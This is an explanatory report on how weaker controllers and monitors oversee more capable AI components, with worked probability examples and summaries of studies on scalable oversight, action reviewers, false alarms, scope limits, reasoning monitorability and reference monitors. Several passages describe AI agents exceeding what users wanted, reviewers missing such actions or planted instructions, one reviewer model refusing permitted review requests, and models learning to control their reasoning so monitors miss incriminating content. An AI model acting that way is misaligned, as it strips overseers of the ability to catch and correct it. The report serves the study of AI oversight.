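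Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often a weaker overseer succeeds as the gap grows. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to reach the right verdict and an opponent tries to prevent it. They then rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is d points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

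1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Equal players each win half the time. An overseer that is 400 points behind wins 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent.

This deficit is in skill at the game itself, and a model can be far behind in general ability without being as far behind in a particular game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. In their mathematical model, greater general ability makes no difference to a player's skill at a game until the player has enough to play it at all. Skill then rises steadily with general ability and levels off once there is nothing left to improve, as in noughts and crosses.

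How much general ability improves skill at an oversight game depends on the game and the role. If an overseer's skill rises by half a point for each point of general ability, a gain of 400 general points adds only 200 in the game. In debate, judges improved with general ability, but debaters hardly did. In a game about flaws in code, greater general ability helped the opponent more than the overseer.

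Engels and colleagues estimate that, at a general gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in debate and between 9 and 14 percent of the time in three other games, which involved hidden roles, code review and a simulated conflict between an AI system and its monitor. Debate would be barely better than guessing, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas a player who guesses almost never wins the other games. These estimates are extrapolations, since the models in the study covered a range of only 274 general points.

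### Chains of overseers

A company might use intermediate models to oversee a model much more capable than the one it trusts. A small trusted model oversees a medium one and, if that succeeds, the medium model oversees a large one. This makes the capability gap smaller at each stage, but every stage has to succeed.

Let G be the general gap between the first overseer and the final target, and let D be the target's lead over the first overseer in the game. If skill in both roles rises by one point for each general point, a chain of n equal steps succeeds with probability

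1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))ⁿ, where d = D − G + G/n

If the general gap is 400 points and the game gap is 200, overseeing the target directly means playing from 200 points behind, which succeeds 24 percent of the time. A medium model halfway between the overseer and the target would be 200 points weaker than the target as an opponent and 200 points stronger than the first overseer as an overseer. The first overseer would then be level with the medium model, and the medium model level with the target. Both games would be even, so the chance of winning both is 25 percent.

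Now suppose the game favours the overseer, so that D is −200. The first overseer is still 400 points behind in general ability but 200 points ahead in the game. The same calculation gives the second row of the table.

| Game gap | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 200 points ahead | 24% | 25% | 21% | 17% |
| Overseer 200 points ahead | 76% | 83% | 82% | 80% |

With a single step, changing the game raises the chance of success by 52 points. Adding a second step raises it by one point in the first game and seven in the second. Further steps lower it here, although longer chains can help when the general gap is larger. The payments company would therefore probably gain more from making the coding model cite a record for every claim than from putting a medium-sized model between it and the controller.

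The formula treats the steps as independent. If the small and medium models tend to miss the same faults, multiplying their success rates gives too high a figure. The formula also assumes that once the small model has won its game, the medium model is trustworthy enough to oversee the next one. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, so their experiments don't support that assumption.

The games are limited evidence in other ways. They are much simpler than real work, the debates used only 20 questions from each of four collections, and votes in Chatbot Arena partly reflect which style of answer people like. The opponents also acted against the overseer only because a prompt told them to. A model trained for a long time against one particular overseer could be much harder to catch.

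## Combining results and having the final say

The payments company's controller may now have a patch from the coding model, the test results, a critic's warning about the bank's 24-hour limit and a rival patch from another model. It has to combine these into one repair. When the reports conflict, it decides which to rely on. When they all omit something, such as refunds, it has to notice and ask for more work. Then it either keeps the coding model's patch or replaces it.

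The company gave the controller the authority to overrule the coding model, but that authority doesn't make its decisions better than the coding model's. A controller that may overrule every component can still get the best results by rarely doing so.

### When overriding helps

In the earlier example of 100 repairs, the controller rejected 12 of the 20 wrong ones, but also 12 of the 80 correct ones. Suppose it replaces all 24 with its own repairs. If it fixes 40 percent of the wrong ones and spoils every correct one, it gains 4.8 correct repairs and loses 12, so the total falls from 80 to 72.8. Even if it fixed all 12 wrong ones, the total would stay at 80.

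As before, p is the component's accuracy, t the true acceptance rate and n the true rejection rate. Let q be the chance that the controller's replacement for a wrong answer is right. If every correct answer that it replaces becomes wrong, overriding changes the share of correct answers by

(1 − p)nq − p(1 − t)

The first term is the share of answers the controller fixes, and the second is the share it spoils. The table shows what this requires of a controller that rejects half of the wrong answers (n = 0.5) and replaces 40 percent of those with correct ones (q = 0.4).

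| Component's accuracy | Wrong answers fixed, per 1,000 answers | Correct answers, per 1,000 | Share of correct answers the controller must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 600 | more than 86.7% |
| 80% | 40 | 800 | more than 95.0% |
| 90% | 20 | 900 | more than 97.8% |
| 99% | 2 | 990 | more than 99.8% |

If a component is right 90 percent of the time, a controller that replaces just one correct answer in 40 does more harm than good.

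On yes-or-no questions, q, the chance that revising a wrong answer gives the right one, is 1 because there is only one other answer. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) derives the condition for revision to raise accuracy in this case. A model that starts at 90 percent accuracy, for example, must be more than nine times as likely to revise a wrong answer as a correct one. If q is 0.4, it must be more than 22.5 times as likely.

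Overriding a stronger component is less attractive because the component is right more often and judges tend to catch fewer of its errors. q probably falls too, since the problems that a strong component gets wrong are mostly hard ones. A controller that solves 40 percent of all tasks will usually solve fewer than 40 percent of the tasks that a better model got wrong.

The formula leaves out several things. A replacement for a correct answer can also be correct, especially in programming, where many different patches work. If half of such replacements were correct, the controller in the 90 percent row would have to keep only 95.6 percent of correct answers. The formula also counts all errors equally, although a patch that double-charges every customer is much worse than one that fails on a rare refund. And it uses averages. If the controller has looked up two invoice numbers and found that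 they contradict the coding model's explanation, it has a much better reason to reject that patch than you would expect from its overall record.

### Correct results that never reach the answer

A controller can also lose a correct answer without deciding to overrule a component. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as controllers with access to software that monitors a metal-welding machine. The models had to answer questions that a short script could have answered, such as which of eight welds showed the most tool wear. The study treated the software's output as correct, so any wrong answer was the controller's error.

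Three Claude models, including the small Haiku 4.5, answered all 54 of their questions correctly. GPT-4.1 got 7 of 18 right, fewer than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which got 12. In a separate audit, 15 of 72 attempts failed. In most of these failures, the controller hadn't fetched the value that decided the answer, but in four it had fetched the right value and still named the first weld on the list.

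GPT-4.1, the controller, tended to load all eight welds at once, although the software kept only the last one in memory. When Ajenifujah and colleagues made a small change to the interface, restricting it to one call at a time, it answered 60 of 60 questions correctly, compared with 25 of 60 before. The failures came from how the controller loaded the welds and had little to do with whether it could assess them.

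Newer models also sometimes compute a correct result and then fail to give it as their answer. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran a chemistry simulator whose reports could exceed 800,000 characters. Some agents received the whole report, and others received a table of contents from which they could open sections. The two groups computed the correct value about equally often, but agents with the table of contents gave it as their answer less often. In one case, an agent had the right number in its own file, cut off some of the digits and chose the wrong option.

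The CLAWARENA-TEAM benchmark accounts for this risk by scoring only the manager's finished work, so a manager that faithfully relays correct reports from its workers can still fail. Xiong and colleagues don't count how often this happens, but their case studies describe related failures. One manager acknowledged a correction in conversation but never entered it in the document. Another took a humidity reading from a faulty transcript when the recording gave the true value. Most of the managers were probably more capable than their workers, so the benchmark doesn't test weak controllers, but it shows that strong ones can mishandle what they receive.

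The opposite mistake is to keep a wrong result. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) planted errors in what agents received from web searches, other models and code. On average, the agents adopted more than a third of the errors from each source, and 68 percent of those from searches. Some mentioned the correct value and still presented the false one. *MemToC* (2026) points out that counting how often a model follows its tools can't distinguish useful from harmful deference.

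### Choosing one answer or blending several

When several components have answered, the controller can pick one answer or blend them. Blending can produce something worse than any of the originals, even though it sounds safer. Suppose two patches both prevent duplicate charges. One generates a random identifier when the customer clicks "Pay" and stores it for retries. The other calculates an identifier from the order number each time it sends a charge. A careless blend might generate a random identifier each time it sends a charge, so every retry looks like a new purchase and the bank charges the customer again.

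*When Agents Disagree* (2026) distinguishes synthesis, which averages the agents' answers, from selection, which picks one. The advantage of a varied team is that one member may produce an excellent answer, which averaging can dilute. To pick that answer, though, the controller must be able to recognise it.

Language models seem inclined to compromise even when they know who the expert is. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four models discussed how to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire. One member had the official ranking and the reasons for it. The teams' rankings contained 56 percent more error than the expert's own, and 59 percent more when the teams were told who the expert was. In two similar exercises, the more often members proposed a middle position, the worse the team did. But when one member tried to sabotage the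 ranking, the others diluted its influence too.

These exercises used small, old models and had no controller. Pappu and colleagues also report losses of 6 to 41 percent for teams of newer models on standard benchmarks, but those losses are relative to a perfect selector that finds the right answer whenever any member has it. The teams scored two points or less below their best single member on four benchmarks and 10.5 points below it on the fifth.

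A weak controller can learn to combine answers well. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to read several solutions to a mathematics problem and write a final one. The model that wrote the solutions was right 35 percent of the time on a competition test. Taking the most common answer raised this to 45 percent, and the trained combiner reached 50 percent. The combiner also beat majority voting when the solutions came from a stronger model with 8 billion parameters. This is further evidence against the results claim, although the combiner was trained on problems with known answers.

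No method of choosing among answers helps if all of them are wrong. In one test on questions that require several facts, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that in 83 percent of the cases where a majority vote failed, none of the three agents had produced the right answer. A better controller could have corrected at most 17 percent of the failures by choosing a different answer, and would have needed more work done on the questions to correct the rest.

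### People with the final say over AI

There is much more evidence on people who get advice from an AI system and then make the decision themselves. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision.

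Differences here are in standard deviations, a common measure of how widely results vary. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.64, but on average they did 0.23 worse than whichever party was better alone. They outperformed people by 0.46 when people were the better party, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

The next table shows two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, and a newer trial from *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, in which doctors diagnosed kidney diseases with help from GPT-5. The figures are percentages of correct answers. A diagnosis counts as correct if the right disease is among the top three listed.

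| Task | People alone | AI alone | People deciding with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Diagnosing kidney disease | 37.2 | 77.1 | 57.5 |

The AI was equally accurate on birds and hotel reviews, so p was the same in both. The difference must have come from how well people chose when to overrule the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. This fits the detection claim, although two tasks are far too few to establish that claim.

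Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis predate modern language models, and the losses may already have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. But in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review of experiments with generative AI in which AI agents find and read the papers, the 2024 analysis's researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, report that combinations still did worse than the better party. The loss was 0.35 units across 171 comparisons, or 0.20 without outliers. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

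People may decide poorly because they rarely find out when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answers as they went along. When participants received both this feedback and the AI's explanations, humans and AI together scored about 0.3 units higher than the better of the two alone, but when they received explanations without feedback, the combination scored about 0.3 units lower. No study varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

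Conversation seems to help as well. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a model. People alone got 55.5 percent right and GPT-4o alone got 71 percent, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions the model couldn't answer by itself. In a second set of experiments, people who received advice but couldn't reply did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong.

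The first result is a case where the weaker party should have the final say. It also suggests that asking questions is a separate skill, since the people who did best alone were not always those who did best with AI.

### Chess teams

Chess provides a famous case of weaker players directing stronger machines. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, the former world champion Garry Kasparov describes a 2005 online "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs with three computers won. Kasparov wrote that their skill at getting the machines to look deeply into positions outweighed their opponents' better understanding of chess and more powerful hardware.

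The amateurs were much weaker than their programs at choosing moves, so this is a good example of coordination skill without task capability. However, chess programs in 2005 still had weaknesses that an experienced person could recognise, such as misjudging slow, long-term plans. Programs have since become far stronger than any human player, so p in the override condition has risen towards 1, leaving very few errors for a person to correct.

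In top-level correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, almost every game now ends in a draw. The draws may mean that people now add little to the programs, but they are weak evidence of this because two perfect players might always draw. The 2005 tournament shows that weak controllers can improve on strong components with known blind spots, but not whether they still can once those blind spots are gone.

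### What a weaker controller can do instead

A controller that doubts an answer can ask for another attempt instead of writing its own. The next table again covers the 24 repairs that the payments company's controller rejected, assuming that the coding model's second attempt succeeds on 95 percent of the repairs it got right the first time and 30 percent of those it got wrong.

| What the controller does with the 24 rejected repairs | Correct repairs released | Wrong repairs released | Left for an engineer |
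|---|---|---|---|
| Releases them anyway | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Replaces them with its own | 72.8 | 27.2 | 0 |
| Asks the coding model to try again | 83 | 17 | 0 |
| Stops and passes them on | 68 | 8 | 24 |

Before doing any of these, the controller can ask for evidence it can check, such as a billing record. This improves both n and t without making the controller better at writing repairs.

Second attempts can work well because the stronger model still produces the answer. In one test in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), a model answered again, guided by stored reflections, whenever a verifier rejected its first answer. This corrected 38.6 percent of the wrong answers and made 4.5 percent of the right ones wrong. At those rates, retrying raises the accuracy of any component that is right less than about 90 percent of the time.

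The wording of the request matters. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 abandoned 4 of 20 correct answers when asked "Are you sure?", but none when the prompt criticized its reasoning without calling the answer wrong. A controller should therefore describe its specific doubt, such as what happens in a subscription's second month, and leave open whether the patch is faulty.

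A reliable verdict helps partly by protecting correct answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), researchers truthfully told models whether their first answers were right. The models kept 97 to 99.9 percent of their correct answers, which accounted for much of the improvement, especially among weaker models. The models varied widely in how well they corrected wrong answers.

Retrying also has limits. The software company Quesma put Claude Fable 5 in charge of three other Claude models on 89 command-line tasks and told it never to edit files itself. The system solved 78 percent of the tasks on a single attempt and 93 percent at least once in five attempts. A controller can benefit from the extra attempts only if it recognises which one succeeded. Runs with three to five hand-offs succeeded 90 percent of the time and cost $2.41 on average, while those with six or more succeeded half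 the time and cost $9.51. Harder tasks probably needed more hand-offs, but capping the number would still limit wasted spending.

Deferring, or keeping a component's answer despite a doubt, makes sense when the component has a much better record than the controller and a mistake would do little harm. With several components, the controller can defer to their agreement. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) instructs a small controller to accept an answer only if different models reach the same result. This takes almost no ability, but it fails when the models make the same mistake. A fixed formula can also combine the answers. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that statistically combining independent diagnoses from doctors and language models gave better results than either group achieved alone.

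If a mistake would be expensive, the controller can stop after rejecting a repair and pass it to an engineer. In the table, this cuts the number of wrong repairs that reach customers from 20 to 8. The result doesn't depend on q, so the controller doesn't need to be able to write repairs. It does need enough judgment to tell which repairs to reject, and the company needs an engineer with time to examine 24 repairs in every 100, half of which were already correct.

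## Watching a component at work and intervening

Rejecting a bad patch doesn't undo everything a component did while writing it. Suppose the double charges never occur in the coding model's copy of the software, so the payments company lets the model search its live payment logs for the customer who complained. If the model posts other customers' records on a public website while looking for help, rejecting its patch an hour later won't make those records private again. The controller has to detect such actions while the model is working, either directly or through a separate monitor.

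*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes and then watches the effect. A program can run the same loop. The monitor reads each of the coding model's commands before it takes effect, and perhaps also the results of earlier commands and the model's written reasoning. It compares them with the company's request and rules, estimates the risk, and raises an alarm if the estimate passes a threshold. The alarm might block the command, pause the model or call an engineer.

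Oversight can fail because evidence is missing, because the overseer overlooks or misreads it, or because the overseer lacks the authority or time to act on it. A more capable overseer will probably overlook and misread less, but it can't examine logs that nobody kept.

### Why most alarms about rare faults are false

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is bad, and the monitor catches 90 percent of bad actions but also flags 1 percent of harmless ones. Over 100,000 actions, it produces these results:

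| | Bad actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8 percent, are real. The monitor is quite good, since an alarm multiplies the odds that an action is bad by 90, but there are 999 harmless actions for every bad one. Catching every bad action would raise the share of real alarms to only 9 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to 47 percent.

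Alarms can be worth checking even when most of them are false. If checking an alarm costs $10 and a bad action costs $5,000, the company spends $10,890 on checks to prevent $450,000 in losses. At these prices, the monitor should raise an alarm about any action with more than a 0.2 percent chance of being bad.

This assumes that people check later alarms as carefully as the first ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, which can ask permission before it runs certain commands. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, and the rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. A model reviewing the same commands blocked 89 percent. The testers had nothing of their own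 at stake, which may have made them careless, but the decline over a session suggests that attention was a bigger problem than ability.

Users also tend to bypass a noisy system altogether. OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in its automatic code reviewer for this reason.

### Models that approve or block actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reviewing model, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than the Opus models that Claude Code can also use. A first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons at length, but only about the actions the first stage flagged. The last column of the table is calculated assuming that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous.

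| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but causes more misses. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real actions in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted.

When an agent's action is blocked, the agent is told why and usually finds a safer route, so a false alarm does little harm. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings in a person.

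The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't see the results of commands, because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly thought the user had consented. For example, it might take a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite shared history.

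To a monitor watching a component, the controller's instruction looks like the user's request, so anything the controller orders seems authorised. Anthropic therefore reviews each job when the controller assigns it, and reviews the component's actions when the component finishes.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside an enclosed workspace and needed no review. The reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting, approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

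In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of overreaching actions and 99.3 percent of those caused by planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risks and working out what the user wanted. They also warn that the reviewer never sees what happens inside the workspace and doesn't protect against a model that hides its intent.

### When nobody has stated the limits

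*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse figures from an independent test of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The reviewers approved 54 to 93 percent of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope.

The benchmark deliberately leaves that scope vague. A user might ask to have old files deleted without saying that this covers only their own files. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier result, so the reviewers could not have known them.

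Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't solve this. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 out of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer any second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

Adding a sentence that limited the task to a particular owner's files, in a particular environment and from a particular project, helped far more. Miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92 percent to 8–26 percent, and the reviewers blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents themselves received the sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. However, Yang and colleagues wrote these sentences from the answer key, whereas a real user will forget some limits.

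Once the scope was explicit, seeing the results of earlier commands also helped. A command to cancel job 8812 doesn't show whose job it is. In a common test procedure with nine models, reviewers who knew the rule missed 60 percent of out-of-scope cancellations when they couldn't see earlier results, and 4 percent when they could. This counts against Anthropic's decision to withhold all results. As a compromise, ordinary software could look up the job's owner and pass on only that name, which leaves little room for planted instructions.

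A reviewer can also recognise a violation and allow it anyway. In one run with explicit limits, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them, mostly because it judged the effects small or reversible.

### Telling a monitor what to compare

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) found a similar pattern in a simpler task. A customer of a shared service asks for a detail from their own file, and the assistant replies. The monitor has to decide whether the detail in the reply belongs to this customer or has leaked from someone else's file. The test covered 40 kinds of detail, such as delivery addresses and blood groups.

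If the assistant gives another customer's perfectly plausible address, the reply looks just like a correct one, and no monitor that sees only the reply can beat guessing. Xu therefore made some leaks visible by using the wrong kind of detail, as in "your delivery address is O+". If a share v of leaks is visible in this way, the highest achievable accuracy, averaged over leaks and clean replies, is

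50 + 50v percent

For example, if half the leaks are visible, the best monitor catches 50 percent of leaks and passes 100 percent of clean replies, for an average of 75 percent.

When every leak was visible, a 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the list for that kind of detail scored 100 percent. Nine language models averaged 60.9 percent and fell 30 to 49 points short of the maximum. Xu found no link between a model's shortfall and its capability, but only a strong link would show up in a sample of nine.

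Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind raised the average of seven models from 58.9 to 83.8 percent.

A monitor needs more information to detect leaks that look plausible. It can look up the customer's stored value, or repeat the request after changing the other customers' data and check whether the reply changes. The table shows average accuracy in percent on such leaks.

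| What the monitor had | Without a rule for comparing | With a rule |
|---|---|---|
| The reply alone | 50.5 | 50.4 |
| A repeated run | 65.8 | 90.0 |
| The stored value (six models) | 68.2 | 100.0 |

When the model had only the reply, following the rule meant imagining the repeated run, which was useless. The record and the rule worked well only together, as in Yang and colleagues' job cancellations.

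The shortfall may not apply to current models. The strongest models Xu tested were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may well notice unprompted that a blood group isn't an address. Combining a repeated run with a rule worked fairly well in longer sessions (86.3 percent) and on output from a real server program with a known flaw (92.6 percent). It was less reliable for detecting whether an assistant's verdicts follow the user's stated opinion, where models ranged from 50 to 100 percent.

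A rule also covers only the cases its writer thought of. When replies contained an incidental remark as well as the requested detail, monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7 percent of leaks in that detail but 1.4 percent of leaks in the remark. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4 percent of leaks in the remark but also flagged 75.7 percent of clean replies.

The payments company could give its monitor the number of the customer who complained and have it block searches for any other customer. The monitor needs no skill with payment software to do this. But the block wouldn't stop the coding model from copying the name of the customer who complained into a code comment.

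### Choosing when to step in

A monitor that recognises trouble still has to choose when to intervene and what to do. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how much those choices matter. Worker models handled refunds, cancellations and stock corrections for a simulated online shop. A supervisor saw each irreversible action before it took effect and could replace one action per run, without knowing whether the run would fail.

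To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its exact state at the moment of the intervention, applied the supervisor's action, and let the same worker continue from there five times. They then did the same with the worker's original action. If four of five runs succeed with the new action and one of five with the old one, the intervention's effect is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. The subtraction removes successes that the worker would have had on a second try without help.

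The test used 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 heading for success. The net score averages the effect over all 87 runs and deducts five points for each intervention.

| Supervisor | Failing runs interrupted | Effect on failing runs | Good runs interrupted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | +45.5 | 2 of 25 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | +43.5 | 3 of 25 | +27.5 |
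| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | +35.5 | 1 of 25 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | +32.9 | 8 of 25 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | +30.6 | 3 of 25 | +18.1 |

The top two are too close to separate, and only three of the ten differences between pairs of supervisors are statistically significant.

Every supervisor interrupted nearly all the failing runs, so they differed mainly in the timing and content of their interventions. When GPT-6.1 Sol saw the whole record afterwards and knew that the runs had failed, it was among the best at correcting them, with an effect of 45.2 points. When supervising live, it tended to step in early and make the worker read a document, and the worker could still make its mistake afterwards.

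DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had itself been the worker in 41 of the 62 failing runs. Its result suggests that a supervisor can prevent many of a component's failures without being more capable than the component. But all the workers were small models, so the experiment doesn't show what a supervisor can do with a much stronger worker.

The low false-alarm counts also need careful interpretation, because 71 percent of these runs were heading for failure. If only 1 in 100 were, then at the same rates only about 11 percent of Gemini 3.8 Flash's interventions and 3 percent of GPT-6 Luna's would be in failing runs.

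Another weakness is that all the failing runs came from three workers, while 18 of the 25 good ones came from a fourth, Qwen 3.8 Flash. A supervisor could have scored well by recognising Qwen's style. To test this, Canale and Soulis added six good runs by the other workers. Supervisors raised false alarms on 8 percent of the other workers' good runs and 18 percent of Qwen's, whereas relying on style would have produced fewer false alarms on Qwen's runs. A cleaner test, with equal numbers of failures and successes from each worker, has not yet been done.

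### Whether written reasoning stays informative

A monitor can also read the reasoning a component writes before it acts. This should especially help a weak controller, since a sentence such as "the simulated bank ignores repeats, so this will pass" is much easier to understand than the patch that relies on it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

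In March 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. It also tested whether models could deliberately change their reasoning, which would let them leave out whatever a monitor looks for. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3 percent of the time in reasoning of 10,000 characters.

The evidence had changed by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast reports that this control rose from 16.1 to 60.9 percent. OpenAI found no sign of coded messages hidden in ordinary text, and its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which the model was told to try. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and wants ways to check models that don't rely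 on their reasoning.

A controller that depends on readable reasoning could therefore lose much of its ability to detect faults when the company upgrades a component. A log of commands is less vulnerable to upgrades because software outside the component can record it. The log also shows forbidden commands even when the reasoning sounds innocent, though a harmless-looking command may have a bad purpose that only the reasoning reveals.

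### Where a rule is enough

The payments company's monitor might have to answer all of these questions about the coding model:

| Question | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|
| Did it search for a customer other than the one who complained? | The customer's number and a log of searches |
| Is it sending data outside the company? | The destination and a list of approved ones |
| Has it repeated the same failed command 20 times? | A log of commands |
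| Does "clean up the test data" cover this deletion? | A statement of whose data may go, and the owner's name |
| Will its change to the retry code cause trouble later? | An understanding of the payment software |
| What should it do instead? | The same understanding, and a sense of when to step in |

An ordinary program can answer the first three questions, however capable the coding model is, so the detection claim is false for them. The last two require judgment about the work itself. ReplayRCA suggests that a supervisor about as capable as the component can often make that judgment, but the evidence doesn't cover a controller that is much less capable.

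The fourth question can be hard or easy for the monitor to answer. If the company hasn't said whose data may be removed, the monitor has to guess what the company intended, and a stronger model may guess no better. If the controller asks the company before the work begins, the monitor only has to compare two names.

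## Limiting what components can see and do

If the coding model can't release software, the payments company doesn't need a monitor to catch it releasing an unfinished patch. Such a limit removes a whole class of actions, so nobody has to judge them one at a time. In Ashby's terms, it reduces the variety that the controller faces. It works the same way whether the model is careless, manipulated or far more capable than the controller. But someone has to choose the limits well, and the software that enforces them must have no gaps.

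### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It had to assume that some of them would write programs to reach files they weren't cleared for. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed placing a "reference monitor" between programs and everything they might use. When a program tries to read a file, run another program or use a device, the monitor looks up the request in a table of permissions and allows or refuses it.

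Anderson set three requirements. Programs must be unable to tamper with the monitor, every request must pass through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The operating systems of the day were much too big. One that Anderson examined, GCOS III, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Hiring experts to attack a system was no substitute for analysis either, because if they failed to break in, its security was still unknown. (At the time, no such team was known to have failed.)

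An overseer that limits what components can see and do must be simple, and extra capability can be a drawback. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues against using language models as reference monitors because nobody can specify exactly which requests a model will allow, and attackers can write text that exploits its reasoning. The models that review commands in Claude Code and Codex are useful, but they aren't reference monitors by this standard.

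The monitor also needs a good table of permissions. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which is to give each program and user only the permissions the job requires. They also defined "confinement" as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring it can't release them. The payments company needs confinement when it lets the coding model read payment logs.

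### Taking over while recovery is still possible

A fixed table of permissions isn't enough when the same action is safe at one moment and dangerous at another. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, handles such cases in machines like aircraft. As *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains, a complex program that nobody has been able to verify normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified program is ready to take over. Before each command takes effect, the system checks whether the simple program could recover from the state the command would put the machine in. If it could, the command goes ahead. Otherwise the simple program takes over.

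Suppose a complex program drives a trolley along a track towards a barrier and gives one command per second. The simple program can only brake fully, which reduces the speed by 5 metres per second every second. From a speed of v metres per second, the trolley then needs v²/10 metres to stop. A command is therefore safe if

distance covered in the next second + v²/10 < distance to the barrier

where v is the speed at the end of that second. The table shows three possible commands when the trolley is moving at 20 metres per second and the barrier is 65 metres away.

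| Command | Distance covered | Speed afterwards | Braking distance from there | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up by 2 m/s | 21 m | 22 m/s | 48.4 m | 69.4 m | Refuse |
| Hold speed | 20 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 60 m | Allow |
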